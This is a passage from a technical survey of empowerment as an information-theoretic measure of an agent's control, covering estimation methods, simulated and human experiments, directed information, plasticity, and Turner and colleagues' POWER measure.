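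One shortcut, "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends each from where it ends. The linear approximation is much faster still, but it misses sudden changes, such as the moment when a box comes within reach. Recent methods learn an estimate of empowerment instead, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) does this for potential empowerment in large simulated worlds.

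All of these methods need a model of what the actions do. If the agent has to learn that model, its own estimate can differ from its actual empowerment. (That estimate, subjective empowerment, belongs with predictive control.)

### Empowerment per joule

Two agents with the same empowerment may use different amounts of energy to exercise it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule. They divide the mutual information between actions and later observations by the energy the actions are expected to use, and take the highest ratio that any way of choosing actions can achieve.

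If one action uses no energy, the ratio rises without limit as the agent takes the other actions less often. Suppose lighting the desk lamp for a round uses 1 joule and leaving it dark uses none. An agent that lights the lamp in half of the rounds gets 1 bit per round for an average of half a joule, or 2 bits per joule. If it lights the lamp once in a thousand rounds, it gets only 0.011 bits per round but uses an average of 0.001 joules, which is 11.4 bits per joule.

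Takahashi and Hayashi recommend, by default, counting all the energy the agent uses during the episode, including while idle. If the agent in the example also uses 1 joule per round just to keep running, its highest ratio is about 0.69 bits per joule, which it reaches by lighting the lamp in about 38% of rounds. The total should also include the energy for computing and sensing if the agent needs it to get from action to observation. A figure that covers only the motors is a poor measure of the whole agent's efficiency.

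They also suggest reporting a curve in preference to a single ratio, with the most empowerment the agent can achieve at each energy budget. The cart's curve passes through 1.32 bits at a budget of 2 and 2.70 bits at a budget of 10, so five times the energy buys about twice the empowerment. (The cart's budget is in units of squared push, and turning it into joules would require a model of the motor.)

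Landauer's principle suggests a rough upper limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, since erasing one bit of memory at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi and Hayashi offer this limit as a plausible yardstick for control in repeated operation, and add that real machines fall far short of it. Comparing machines with each other is more useful in practice, but only when the same horizon, sensor resolution and rules for counting energy are used for both.

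## Experiments on empowerment in simulated agents and in people

An agent can use empowerment as a motive by always choosing the action that leads to the state where its empowerment is highest. In most experiments on empowerment, researchers build a simulated agent that does this and check whether its behaviour seems sensible. A few experiments test whether people also behave as if they wanted empowerment.

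### Maps, balancing tasks and block worlds

The simplest experiments compute empowerment for each state of a small world and compare the values. Jung and colleagues did this for a taxi on a 5×5 grid with four marked stops, where a passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another. Over three steps, the taxi's empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits in the states they plotted. It was generally higher in the centre of the grid than in the corners. It also rose around the stop where the passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination, because picking up and dropping off have an effect only there. A taxi driver would need to go to the same places, although the calculation used no fares or goals.

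In mazes, empowerment tends to be high in central cells, where the average distance to a random goal is short. An agent that doesn't know its goal yet would do well to wait there, though the goal it gets may still be far away.

Jung and colleagues then had agents use empowerment to choose their actions in three balancing tasks. In one, a motor had to raise a hanging pendulum but was too weak to do it in a single swing. For each state it could reach next, the agent computed the results of 125 sequences of three pushes, then moved to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright and kept it balanced. A controller with the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright as fast as possible behaved nearly the same way.

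The second task was riding a bicycle. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because nothing the rider does makes any difference. The agent stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions. In the third task, a two-part robot gymnast with a motor only at the hips swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. However, one of its three actions was a ready-made controller for balancing in the handstand, so empowerment explains the swing-up better than the balancing.

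Jung and colleagues also built some knowledge of the tasks into the settings. For each task, they looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour, and they chose the amount of noise by trial and error. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the goal were to hold the pendulum at a slant.

In another version of the pendulum task, the agent had to learn what its pushes did, and its behaviour became steady after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, although it performed somewhat better in the end. Much of this difference may not be due to empowerment. The empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that could generalise from a few samples, while RMAX had to visit its grid cells one at a time. The empowerment agent also got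 a bonus for trying actions whose results it couldn't yet predict, so empowerment alone did not determine its behaviour.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed agents in a world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft, where they could move and could pick up, place and destroy blocks. An agent estimated the empowerment of a state by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different locations where it ended up.

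Three agents with different bodies each started in the same small world and took 1,000 turns:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases.
- A flying agent cleared away the blocks in the middle, which were only obstacles to it.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly left the ground as it was, because it couldn't get out of a hole once it had dug one.

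The last agent's score still included the places at the bottom of such holes, because empowerment counts the states an agent can reach whether or not it can come back. Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each agent would have in the others' worlds. The climbing agent and the flying agent each had more empowerment than the other in the world it had built itself, so the structures suited the bodies of the agents that made them.

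Other worlds contained lava, which kills any agent that moves next to it. Dead agents can't move, so they have no empowerment. When a stream of lava divided the world, the agent usually bridged it within 50 turns. When lava spread across the surface, agents built small islands, dug covered tunnels or dammed the flow, and none died in about 50 runs. Each agent only moved to the next state from which it could reach the most locations, although its behavior looks like planning.

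Salge and colleagues concede that a penalty for touching lava would also have kept the agents alive, though it would not have led them to dig tunnels to move through. They did not run an agent with that penalty for comparison. Because actions had deterministic results and only location counted, the experiment also can't show whether the agents sought empowerment or simply room to move.

### Empowerment as a number of skills

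Simulating action sequences from every state is impractical in a large world, so *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses skills instead. A skill, such as walking north or gathering wood, is a policy that the agent follows for a while, reacting to what it sees. The empowerment of a state is then the most information that the choice of skill can carry about later states.

As with action sequences, skills count separately only if their results differ, so an agent with four skills that have reliably different results has at least 2 bits of empowerment. In this sense, empowerment corresponds to the effective number of skills an agent can execute from a state. It isn't an exact count because the method uses a continuous range of skills whose results partly overlap.

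To estimate empowerment, the method trains a classifier to work out which skill the agent was using from the state where it started and a later state. The score for each guess is

log₂ (probability given to the true skill / probability of that skill by chance)

With four equally likely skills, the chance probability is 0.25. A classifier that always gives the true skill a probability of 0.8 scores log₂(0.8/0.25), or 1.68 bits, when the true figure is 2 bits. On average, the score can't exceed the information the skills carry, and the agent may not have learned the best set of skills. In theory, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on empowerment.

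The agent learns two policies together, one for finding empowered states and one for carrying out skills. In Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, training repeats these steps:

1. The agent follows the first policy for 100 steps.
2. It then picks a skill at random and follows it for up to 900 steps.
3. The program copies the state in which the agent switched policies and runs other random skills from there. The classifier learns from these runs which skills lead to which later states.
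4. The skill policy receives a higher reward the better the classifier can identify the skill, so different skills come to have more distinct results.
5. The program averages the expected scores of eight random skills from a given state, which gives an estimate of that state's empowerment.
6. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to go to states from which the agent can do many different things.

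Because the policies switch within an episode, the agent practises its skills in the places where the first policy takes it. When the researchers trained both policies from the same starting state instead, the first policy no longer reliably found good states.

### From a simulated ant to Crafter

The researchers tested the method on a simulated ant in a walled arena with a ball. When they calculated empowerment over everything in the simulation, including the ant's position and joint angles, the ant walked to the centre and stayed there, since it could do less near the walls. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In another task, a gripper moved close to some blocks and used its skills to knock them in different directions.

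The researchers compared these results with two earlier methods, VIM and LatentGCE, which estimate empowerment over fixed sequences of actions. VIM's ant barely moved in either version of the arena. LatentGCE's ant also stayed put in the first version, and in the second it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do little more with it. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older methods, because neither had complete public code and the researchers had to reconstruct parts of both.

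Crafter is much harder. It has 17 actions, the agent sees only part of the world, and there are 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. The agents received no reward for these achievements but unlocked 7 or 8 of them per episode after a billion steps of training. The best published result for agents exploring without outside rewards was about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

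That figure comes from an earlier study. The researchers did not run VIM or LatentGCE in Crafter, so there is no direct comparison in that game with another way of maximising empowerment. The training budget also leaves out the extra runs from copied states, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted, so the new agents had nearly twice as much simulated experience as was counted in the headline comparison.

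In a typical episode, an agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led it to plant a tree, collect stone, make a pickaxe, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents also built what the researchers call houses out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The researchers selected examples of building from all five training runs, so the examples don't show how common it was.

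Some of this behaviour follows fairly directly from the reward. The researchers calculated empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its health would also be rewarded for being able to lower it. This reward encourages the agent to collect materials and make tools, which give it more ways to change its inventory. The houses are more surprising because they aren't part of the inventory. But placing a plant or a table uses up an item, so some of the building may be a by-product of skills that spend materials in different ways.

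The agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, although survival was not part of the inventory either. A separate agent, rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. An incentive to survive therefore can't explain everything the empowerment agents did.

### Do people seek empowerment?

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. The researchers measured an object's empowerment by how useful it was for making further objects, and players tended to prefer combinations that gave them more options for making further objects.

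This dataset is impressively large, but the game makes it hard to distinguish empowerment from a far-sighted preference for novelty. An object with many uses leads to many new objects, so a player who only wanted to discover as much as possible would also have good reason to make it.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) separated control from variety more directly in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and to 120 adults. Each machine turned one star into another and had slots of three sizes.

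| Machine | What it produced | Empowerment over star size |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same size from every slot | 0 bits |
| Matching | a size that matched the slot | 1.58 bits |
| Random | a random size from any slot | 0 bits |

Yiu and colleagues call the constant machine "purely controllable" because its result is predictable, but the choice of slot makes no difference to it.

When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine, while 20% of children and about 7% of adults chose the random one. (The paper gives this last figure as 66.7%, which is impossible alongside the 75% and is apparently a misplaced decimal point.) These choices count against a simple preference for novelty, since the random machine produced just as many sizes.

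The study does less to rule out expected reward as an explanation, because "work" meant making new things and the matching machine is the most useful one for that. The question about which machine to keep for play comes closer to measuring a desire for control for its own sake. On that question, 59% of adults but only 31% of children chose the matching machine, and the children's choices were spread about evenly across all three machines.

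A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used one machine that controlled only the size of a star and another that controlled only its brightness. Most participants chose the size machine to make bigger things and the brightness machine to make brighter ones. Each machine gives 1.58 bits of empowerment over the star as a whole, so these choices reflect which kind of control suited the goal.

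Older experiments with infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, come closer to showing a desire for control for its own sake. Infants smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably caused an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. They also kept kicking or turning their heads to move a mobile after they had mostly stopped looking at it, which is hard to explain if the reward was seeing it move.

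*Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) makes the clearest comparison with expected reward. Its 71 participants repeatedly chose which of two 3×3 rooms they would rather be in, before a gold coin appeared in a random outer cell. The experimenter would then choose the best action available in that room. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable those actions were.

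Suppose one room has two actions, each certain to reach a different outer cell. A second room also has two actions, but each is equally likely to end in either of two cells, and the actions share no cells. With eight outer cells, both rooms give a 25% chance of collecting the coin and 1 bit of ordinary empowerment. In the first room, the agent can reach two of the cells and is certain to collect the coin if it appears in either, while in the second it can reach four and has a 50% chance if the coin appears in any of them.

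Modirshanechi and colleagues proposed a measure called degree-ℓ empowerment to capture preferences of this kind. It takes the highest probability of reaching each state with any single action, then combines these probabilities across states. The measure favours states the agent can reach for certain when ℓ is above 1, and gives more weight to states the agent might reach when ℓ is below 1. When ℓ is 1, it is equivalent to expected reward.

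This measure best explained the choices of 50 participants. About two thirds of them preferred possible reach, about one third preferred certain reach, and none fitted the value of 1. Expected reward therefore explains these 50 participants' choices poorly. This is less clear for another 17 participants, whose choices mostly followed the number of actions in each room, because a room with more actions will often have a higher expected reward too.

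### Two ways to find control that isn't there

A model can also make an agent look more powerful than it is. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* guards against two such errors with small test systems in which the agent has no control.

An agent can move without having control over its environment. A clockwork toy that walks across a table changes its surroundings at every step, but it has only one available action, so its empowerment is zero at every horizon.

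The other error is to mistake structure in the environment for the agent's choice. In the second test system, an outside schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent's empowerment is 0 bits if the schedule is modeled as part of the environment, but the same calculation gives 1 bit if the schedule is modeled as the agent's action. In the four-lamp example, counting the timer's setting among the agent's actions would be the same mistake and would give the agent one bit of power over the street lamp.

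Using interventions instead of records fixed the mistake for the agent that always moved its switch at dusk, but it would not fix this one. Changing the timer does change the street lamp, so an experiment on the timer would still give 1 bit. Researchers have to establish whether the agent can set the timer before they start the calculation.

### Behaviour as evidence for a measure of power

The simulations make a good case for empowerment as a motive, especially when an agent has to stay alive or doesn't know its goals yet. They are weaker evidence that the number measures power, because an agent can behave usefully while maximising something else. In Crafter, the researchers tried leaving out a correction that the classifier's score needs if it is to be a lower bound on empowerment. The agents then unlocked more than nine achievements, which was better than before, although their reward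 no longer estimated empowerment. With the full correction throughout training, they learned far fewer. (The main version of *Scaling Empowered Agents* starts without the correction and phases it in.)

Conversely, in the ant arena, a more flexible classifier gave a higher empowerment estimate than the standard one, but the ant covered less ground. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a rising score means rising power.

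The human experiments have a similar limitation, since people's sense of control may differ from the control they have. Modirshanechi and colleagues found a preference for possible reach, which in its extreme form would count every state that could occur. The coin lamp would then score as highly as the desk lamp, because both could end up lit or dark, even though the agent can't influence the coin.

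A more informative test is to change an agent's control deliberately and see whether its measured empowerment changes too. In one experiment in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, an agent moves left or right around a ring and sometimes slips. As the slipping decreased in two stages, the agent's median empowerment over two steps rose from 0.73 to 1.00 and then 1.34 bits. Another experiment compared a ring where the effect of a move depended on its timing with one where it didn't. Over one step, empowerment was 1.05 bits in both. Over two steps, it was 1.12 bits without the timing effect and 1.66 bits with it, because the order of the moves then gave the agent more outcomes to choose from.

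These results are desirable in a measure of power, but they follow largely from the definition of channel capacity. A harder test would give agents a wide range of goals, chosen independently of the empowerment calculation, and check whether the agents achieve more of these goals when they start from states with higher empowerment.

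## Influence in both directions: empowerment and plasticity

The original definition of empowerment applies to an agent that fixes its actions in advance. Most agents react to what they see, and the mutual information between their actions and observations then overstates their power, because it also includes the environment's influence on them. Suppose an agent sets its switch each round to match what the coin lamp showed in the round before. Over two rounds, the second switch position always matches the lamp's first state, so the actions and observations share 1 bit of mutual information even though the agent has no influence on the coin.

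### Directed information

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the solution to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s studied communication between two parties that influence each other. Marko applied the idea to a pair of monkeys and described a "dictator" pattern, in which one monkey's behaviour was harder to predict than the other's and also had more influence on it. In 1990 James Massey gave the definition that researchers now use. For an agent that acts first in each round, the directed information from actions to observations is

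I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

with one term for each round i. Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce the uncertainty about the current observation, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. Later actions don't appear in it, so the agent gets no credit for copying the coin lamp afterwards.

The flow in the other direction is

I(O ↪ A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

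The hooked arrow marks a delay of one step, which is there because the agent acts before it sees that round's observation. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two flows add up to the mutual information:

I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O ↪ A)

This is the conservation law of directed information. One example is the desk lamp whose loose wire makes it do the opposite of the switch one time in ten. The agent picks a switch position at random in the first round, then sets the switch in the second round to match what the lamp just showed. *InfoMat* (2024) arranges such cases in a grid, where each cell holds the information that one action and one observation share, given the actions before that action and the observations before that observation.

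| | First observation | Second observation |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Second action | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

The first action has 0.53 bits of influence on the lamp. The loose wire adds 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which the agent then copies into its second action. The second action adds nothing to the flow from agent to lamp, because the lamp's state in the first round already determines that action.

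The grid also gives a short proof of the conservation law. The mutual information between two sequences always equals the sum of all the cells, which is 1 bit here. The cells on or above the diagonal, where the action came first, add up to I(A → O), and the cells below it, where the observation came first, add up to I(O ↪ A).

Directed information depends on the order of events, which isn't enough to establish causation. If an agent always moves its switch at dusk and dawn, a record of only the switch and the street lamp can show 1 bit of directed information from one to the other, even if neither affects the other. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a set of research notes, objects to such measures for this reason, but adds that work by Maxim Raginsky weakens the objection. Raginsky's *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) connects directed information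 to Pearl's interventions and shows how it can express the strength of a causal effect. The problem doesn't arise in a loop containing only the agent and its environment, where each side's output depends only on their shared history and its own independent randomness.

### Closed-loop empowerment

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react. The maximum now runs over policies instead of fixed sequences of actions:

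𝔈 = max over policies of I(A → O)

For an agent that doesn't react, directed information equals mutual information. For one that does, it can be smaller but never larger.

Reacting increases an agent's empowerment only in some environments. It makes no difference if each round is independent of the last. For example, the faulty desk lamp gives 1.06 bits over two rounds whether or not the agent looks at the lamp in between. But suppose someone tosses the scrambled lamp's hidden coin only once, before the first round, and only the lamp's state in the second round counts. An agent that commits to both switch positions in advance then has 0 bits of empowerment, while one that looks at the lamp after the first round has 1 bit, because it can work out how the coin landed and choose whether the lamp is lit.

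### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues took the flow from observations to actions as a measure in its own right and called it plasticity. They wanted to apply it to any stretch of an agent's life, for example to ask how much the morning's observations influenced the afternoon's actions. Massey's definition requires two sequences of equal length that both begin at the start of time, so Abel and colleagues generalised it. The generalised directed information from X in rounds a to b to Y in rounds c to d is

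I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σ I(X[a:min(b,i)] ; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1])

where i runs from the later of a and c up to d. Each term again includes only those X's that could have influenced Yᵢ. The condition on X[1:a−1] removes influences from before the window. For instance, if X₁ fixes both X₃ and Y₄, then X₃ and Y₄ will agree without either having influenced the other. The conservation law still holds, with mutual information given the earlier history in place of plain mutual information.

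An agent's plasticity relative to a set of environments is then

𝔓 = max over environments of I(O[a:b] → A[c:d])

An agent has zero plasticity if its actions depend only on its own past actions or on how much time has passed, or if it picks every action at random. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a talk by Abel, describes small experiments in which an agent chose between two uncertain rewards. The agent's plasticity fell as it chose at random more often.

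Plasticity in this sense covers reacting as well as learning. An agent that always copies the coin lamp has 1 bit of plasticity per round, even though it never changes its rule. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the agent's internal parameters change. Abel and colleagues suggest instead replacing the actions in the formula with the agent's policies or internal states.

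They define empowerment as the maximum of the same generalised measure over a set of agents. They often reduce that set to a single agent, which gives what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment. This is the influence an agent has with its actual policy, rather than its potential power. For example, an agent that never touches its desk lamp has no effective empowerment over the lamp.

Abel and colleagues' definition counts every observation in the window, while the original empowerment counts only the observation after the last action. The two can therefore differ even for agents that don't react, although Abel and colleagues also say that they agree in that case. Over two rounds with a working desk lamp, the original gives 1 bit and theirs gives 2.

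### The mirror

The main result of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof relies on a symmetry in the definitions. Agent and environment are both functions from histories to probabilities, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. Seen as an agent, the environment outputs observations and takes actions as inputs. Its empowerment is therefore the directed information from observations to actions, which is also the definition of the agent's plasticity.

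This makes the result nearly a matter of definition, but the result does clarify how much an agent's empowerment depends on its environment. An agent has no empowerment if its actions don't affect the environment.

The paper's example is a poker game between Alice and Bob in which each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. According to Abel and colleagues, a player with more chips can make more different bets and so has more empowerment, while the opponent has more to react to. The extra chips give only potential power, since a player who folds every hand has no effective empowerment, however many chips they have.

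The claim about chips needs qualifying even for potential power. Alice's empowerment here is her influence on what Bob does. If Bob can only call or fold, her bet can influence his reply by at most 1 bit, even if she can choose from a hundred bet sizes. If she wins all his chips and he leaves the table, she has no empowerment left. This seems a strange result for the winner, and it arises because the interface includes Bob's actions but not the money.

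### The tension between the two

An agent can't have the maximum of both quantities at once. For actions in rounds a to b and observations in rounds c to d,

effective empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{(b − a + 1) log₂|A|, (d − c + 1) log₂|O|}

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. By the conservation law, the sum on the left is the mutual information between the two windows given the earlier history. This can't exceed the entropy of either window, and the right-hand side is the most entropy that either could have.

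The formula above corrects two errors in the printed theorem, which uses b − a and d − c and pairs each window with the wrong set. Both differences are zero for a single round, so the printed limit would be zero, yet an agent that flips a working desk lamp's switch at random has 1 bit of effective empowerment. The argument in the paper's appendix supports the corrected formula.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its current room. In room i the lever works with probability i/n, and otherwise a fair coin decides the light. The mouse has no control in room 0 and, they say, full control in room n. But in their description, the coin also decides the light whenever the mouse leaves the lever alone. So even in room n, the mouse could make the light change but couldn't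 keep it as it is, which gives only 0.32 bits of empowerment per step.

A lever with "on" and "off" positions suits the purpose better. Suppose that in each of five rooms, the mouse sets the lever at random, looks at the light, and then moves the lever to match it. The table covers the two actions and the observation between them.

| Room | Lever works | Effective empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
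| 0 | never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 25% of the time | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | always | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The limit for these windows is 1 bit, and the mouse reaches it in every room. The faulty desk lamp is like a lever that works 80% of the time, so it would fit between the last two rooms. The more the mouse controls the light, the less it can learn from the light. If the coin's bias drifted over time, a mouse that stayed in room 4 would never find out.

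The tension matters only for an agent near the limit. As Abel pointed out in the talk that Hadi describes, an agent with little empowerment and little plasticity can gain both at once. A mouse that never touches its lever has neither, so in room 2 it would gain both by adopting the routine above.

The limit also applies to each pair of windows separately. Suppose an agent copies the coin lamp for ten rounds and then flips the desk lamp's switch at random for another ten. It has 10 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment in the first phase, and the reverse in the second. Its early plasticity doesn't reduce its later empowerment. In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared this to growing up, since many animals start life with high plasticity and little control and gradually exchange one for the other. Abel gave the example of a language model with fixed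 weights, which may respond strongly to its input within one conversation but doesn't adapt at all over months.

### A Bellman equation for plasticity

The definition of plasticity doesn't say how to find a policy that has a lot of it. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, offer a method for Markov decision processes. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the best available sum of an immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Theirs is

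V(s, a) = max over π of E[log₂(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

Here s and a are the previous state and action, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the agent's next action. The policy π gives the probability of a′ after the agent has seen s′, and q gives the probability of a′ before then. The average of the logarithm is the information the new state provides about the next action.

Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a unique solution, which a program can approximate by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. They also prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under such a policy, the new state determines the next action, so the immediate reward is the entropy of that action before the new state is known. Ignoring later rewards, the agent should therefore divide the possible new states among its actions so that the actions are as close to equally likely as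 possible. If three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and there are two actions, the best division assigns one action to the first state and the other action to the remaining two, for a reward of 1 bit.

With |A| actions and |S| possible next states, there are |A|^|S| divisions, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. Lucas and Precup treat the problem like packing a knapsack, with each state's probability as its weight, and discard the worse of any two partial divisions that put the same weight on each action.

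They tested the method in three small environments:

- In a world with two states, where the agent's action makes a difference in only one of them, the policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.
- On a five-lane road with random wind, the lowest values came from steering off the edge. The wind can't then move the agent out of its lane, so the next state is certain and carries no information.
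- In a grid with one room where every move led to a random cell and another where moves worked reliably, the agent went to the random room.

The last result shows a problem with maximising plasticity alone, since there is nothing to learn in the random room except that it is random. Lucas and Precup suggest combining their method with empowerment and reward, but haven't yet done so.

Their equation also measures something slightly different from directed information. It counts only the information that the latest state adds to the previous state and action, and they found policies with equal value but different total plasticity. For now, it can be used to compute highly plastic policies in small worlds with known transition probabilities. It doesn't provide a way to estimate an existing agent's plasticity from its behaviour.

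### Does having both make something an agent?

Abel and colleagues suggest that having some plasticity and some empowerment is necessary and sufficient for being an agent. They present this as speculation and leave a full analysis for later. The condition rules out some clear non-agents, such as a clockwork toy, which doesn't react to anything, and a weather station, which records the rain but can't affect anything it observes.

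The mirror result creates a difficulty, because the environment passes this test whenever the agent does. The mouse's corridor would count as an agent, and so would much simpler things. Suppose a device sets the switch to match the lamp's last state but gets it wrong one time in ten, and the faulty desk lamp follows the switch with the same error rate. Each influences the other by about 0.21 bits per round, so both qualify as agents, although each only copies the other with occasional errors. Abel said in the talk that the two quantities were only part of an account of agency, since they leave out goals and internal models. On that view, the test might still state a necessary condition for agency.

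Nonzero plasticity is also problematic as a necessary condition for agency, because an agent's plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment. In such an environment, the agent's past actions determine everything it has observed, so its observations add no information that helps predict its next action. A person finding their way out of a maze with fixed walls would therefore have zero plasticity and would not count as an agent.

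Abel and colleagues reply that a deterministic environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent had nothing to react to. They connect plasticity to a set of environments that an experimenter could create by intervening. But the definition takes the highest value from any single environment in the set, which is still zero if all of them are deterministic.

Suppose a desk lamp may have normal or reversed wiring. An agent puts the switch up, sees whether the lamp is lit, and then chooses the position that lights it. The agent adapts to the wiring, yet it has zero plasticity in each environment and therefore zero relative to the pair. If a coin toss decides the wiring before the first round, the same agent has 1 bit of plasticity. The definition seems to need a probability for each environment, not just a list of possible environments.

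The same problem affects deterministic agents, which all have zero effective empowerment by the paper's formula. Anyone who knows such an agent's rule and its past observations can work out all its actions so far, so the actions add nothing to a prediction of the next observation. This is true of a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position, however well it plays, and it explains why Lucas and Precup's policy had zero effective empowerment. Potential empowerment avoids the problem, but it depends on the environment and the available actions, so it gives little information about the system choosing them.

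Abel and colleagues also reply that a deterministic environment may look random to an agent with limited memory. For example, an agent that can remember only five observations has forgotten some of its past by the seventh step. They suggest that a version of plasticity based on the agent's beliefs or memories would capture this. Such a version could help when the agent acts at random and then forgets what it did. But if the agent is deterministic too, the interaction can run in only one way, so every entropy is zero, including that of the agent's memories. The measure would then need probabilities that describe the agent's own uncertainty.

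## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Philosophers who take the dispositional view define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is a kind of power on this view because it helps with most things a person might want. Someone tied to a chair has little power because they can achieve few goals. Empowerment, by contrast, counts the results an agent can tell apart, even if nobody has a goal that depends on the difference. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the dispositional view into a formula for Markov decision processes, called POWER.

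### From optimal value to POWER

A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from state s, so it measures how well the agent could pursue that goal. Averaging V*(s) over many reward functions gives a first measure of how well the agent could pursue goals in general.

This average has two faults. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent adds up more and more rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

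POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Rescaling makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward the agent could expect from the next step onwards, with earlier steps counting for more.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward r forever, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which is 1/2 on average. In another state, the agent can stay forever or move to a second state and stay there. It picks the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With n states to choose from where it can stay forever, the average is n/(n + 1), so a third option adds 0.083 and a tenth adds 0.009.

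An option adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay in the state it leads to. If the agent must return immediately after each visit to the second state, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

For the lamps, suppose the reward depends only on whether the lamp is lit. The desk lamp gives a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can always put it in whichever condition it prefers. With the loose wire, POWER falls to 0.63. The street lamp, the coin lamp and the scrambled lamp with its coin hidden all give 1/2. An agent with no influence scores 1/2 instead of 0 because it still collects an average reward. Subtracting that average would give it a score of 0, as one would expect from a measure of power.

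POWER uses a discount rate γ where empowerment uses a horizon, but a very patient agent (γ near 1) raises the same difficulty as a very long horizon. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, POWER becomes the same across all states the agent can move back and forth between, and only irreversible steps still change it.

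### Three counterexamples to empowerment

Turner and colleagues give three small environments in which empowerment behaves oddly. In one of them, its value depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. This can happen in a corridor with four rooms if the agent must return to the corridor after each step into a room. From the corridor, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment over any odd number of steps and 0 bits over any even number. The agent's POWER in the corridor is (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

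The other two environments have the same empowerment. In a small version of the pair, an agent enters one of two halls and then one of two rooms, where it stays. In the first building each hall leads to only one room, and in the second each hall leads to both. In both buildings the agent can choose between two places after any number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But an agent that wants to see the left hall and end up in the right room can do both only in the second building. With γ at 0.5, the agent's POWER at the entrance is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

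Turner and colleagues accept that a different version of empowerment could handle these cases, perhaps one that measures the channel capacity from actions to whole sequences of states. That version would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second, but trivial differences would also raise its value more.

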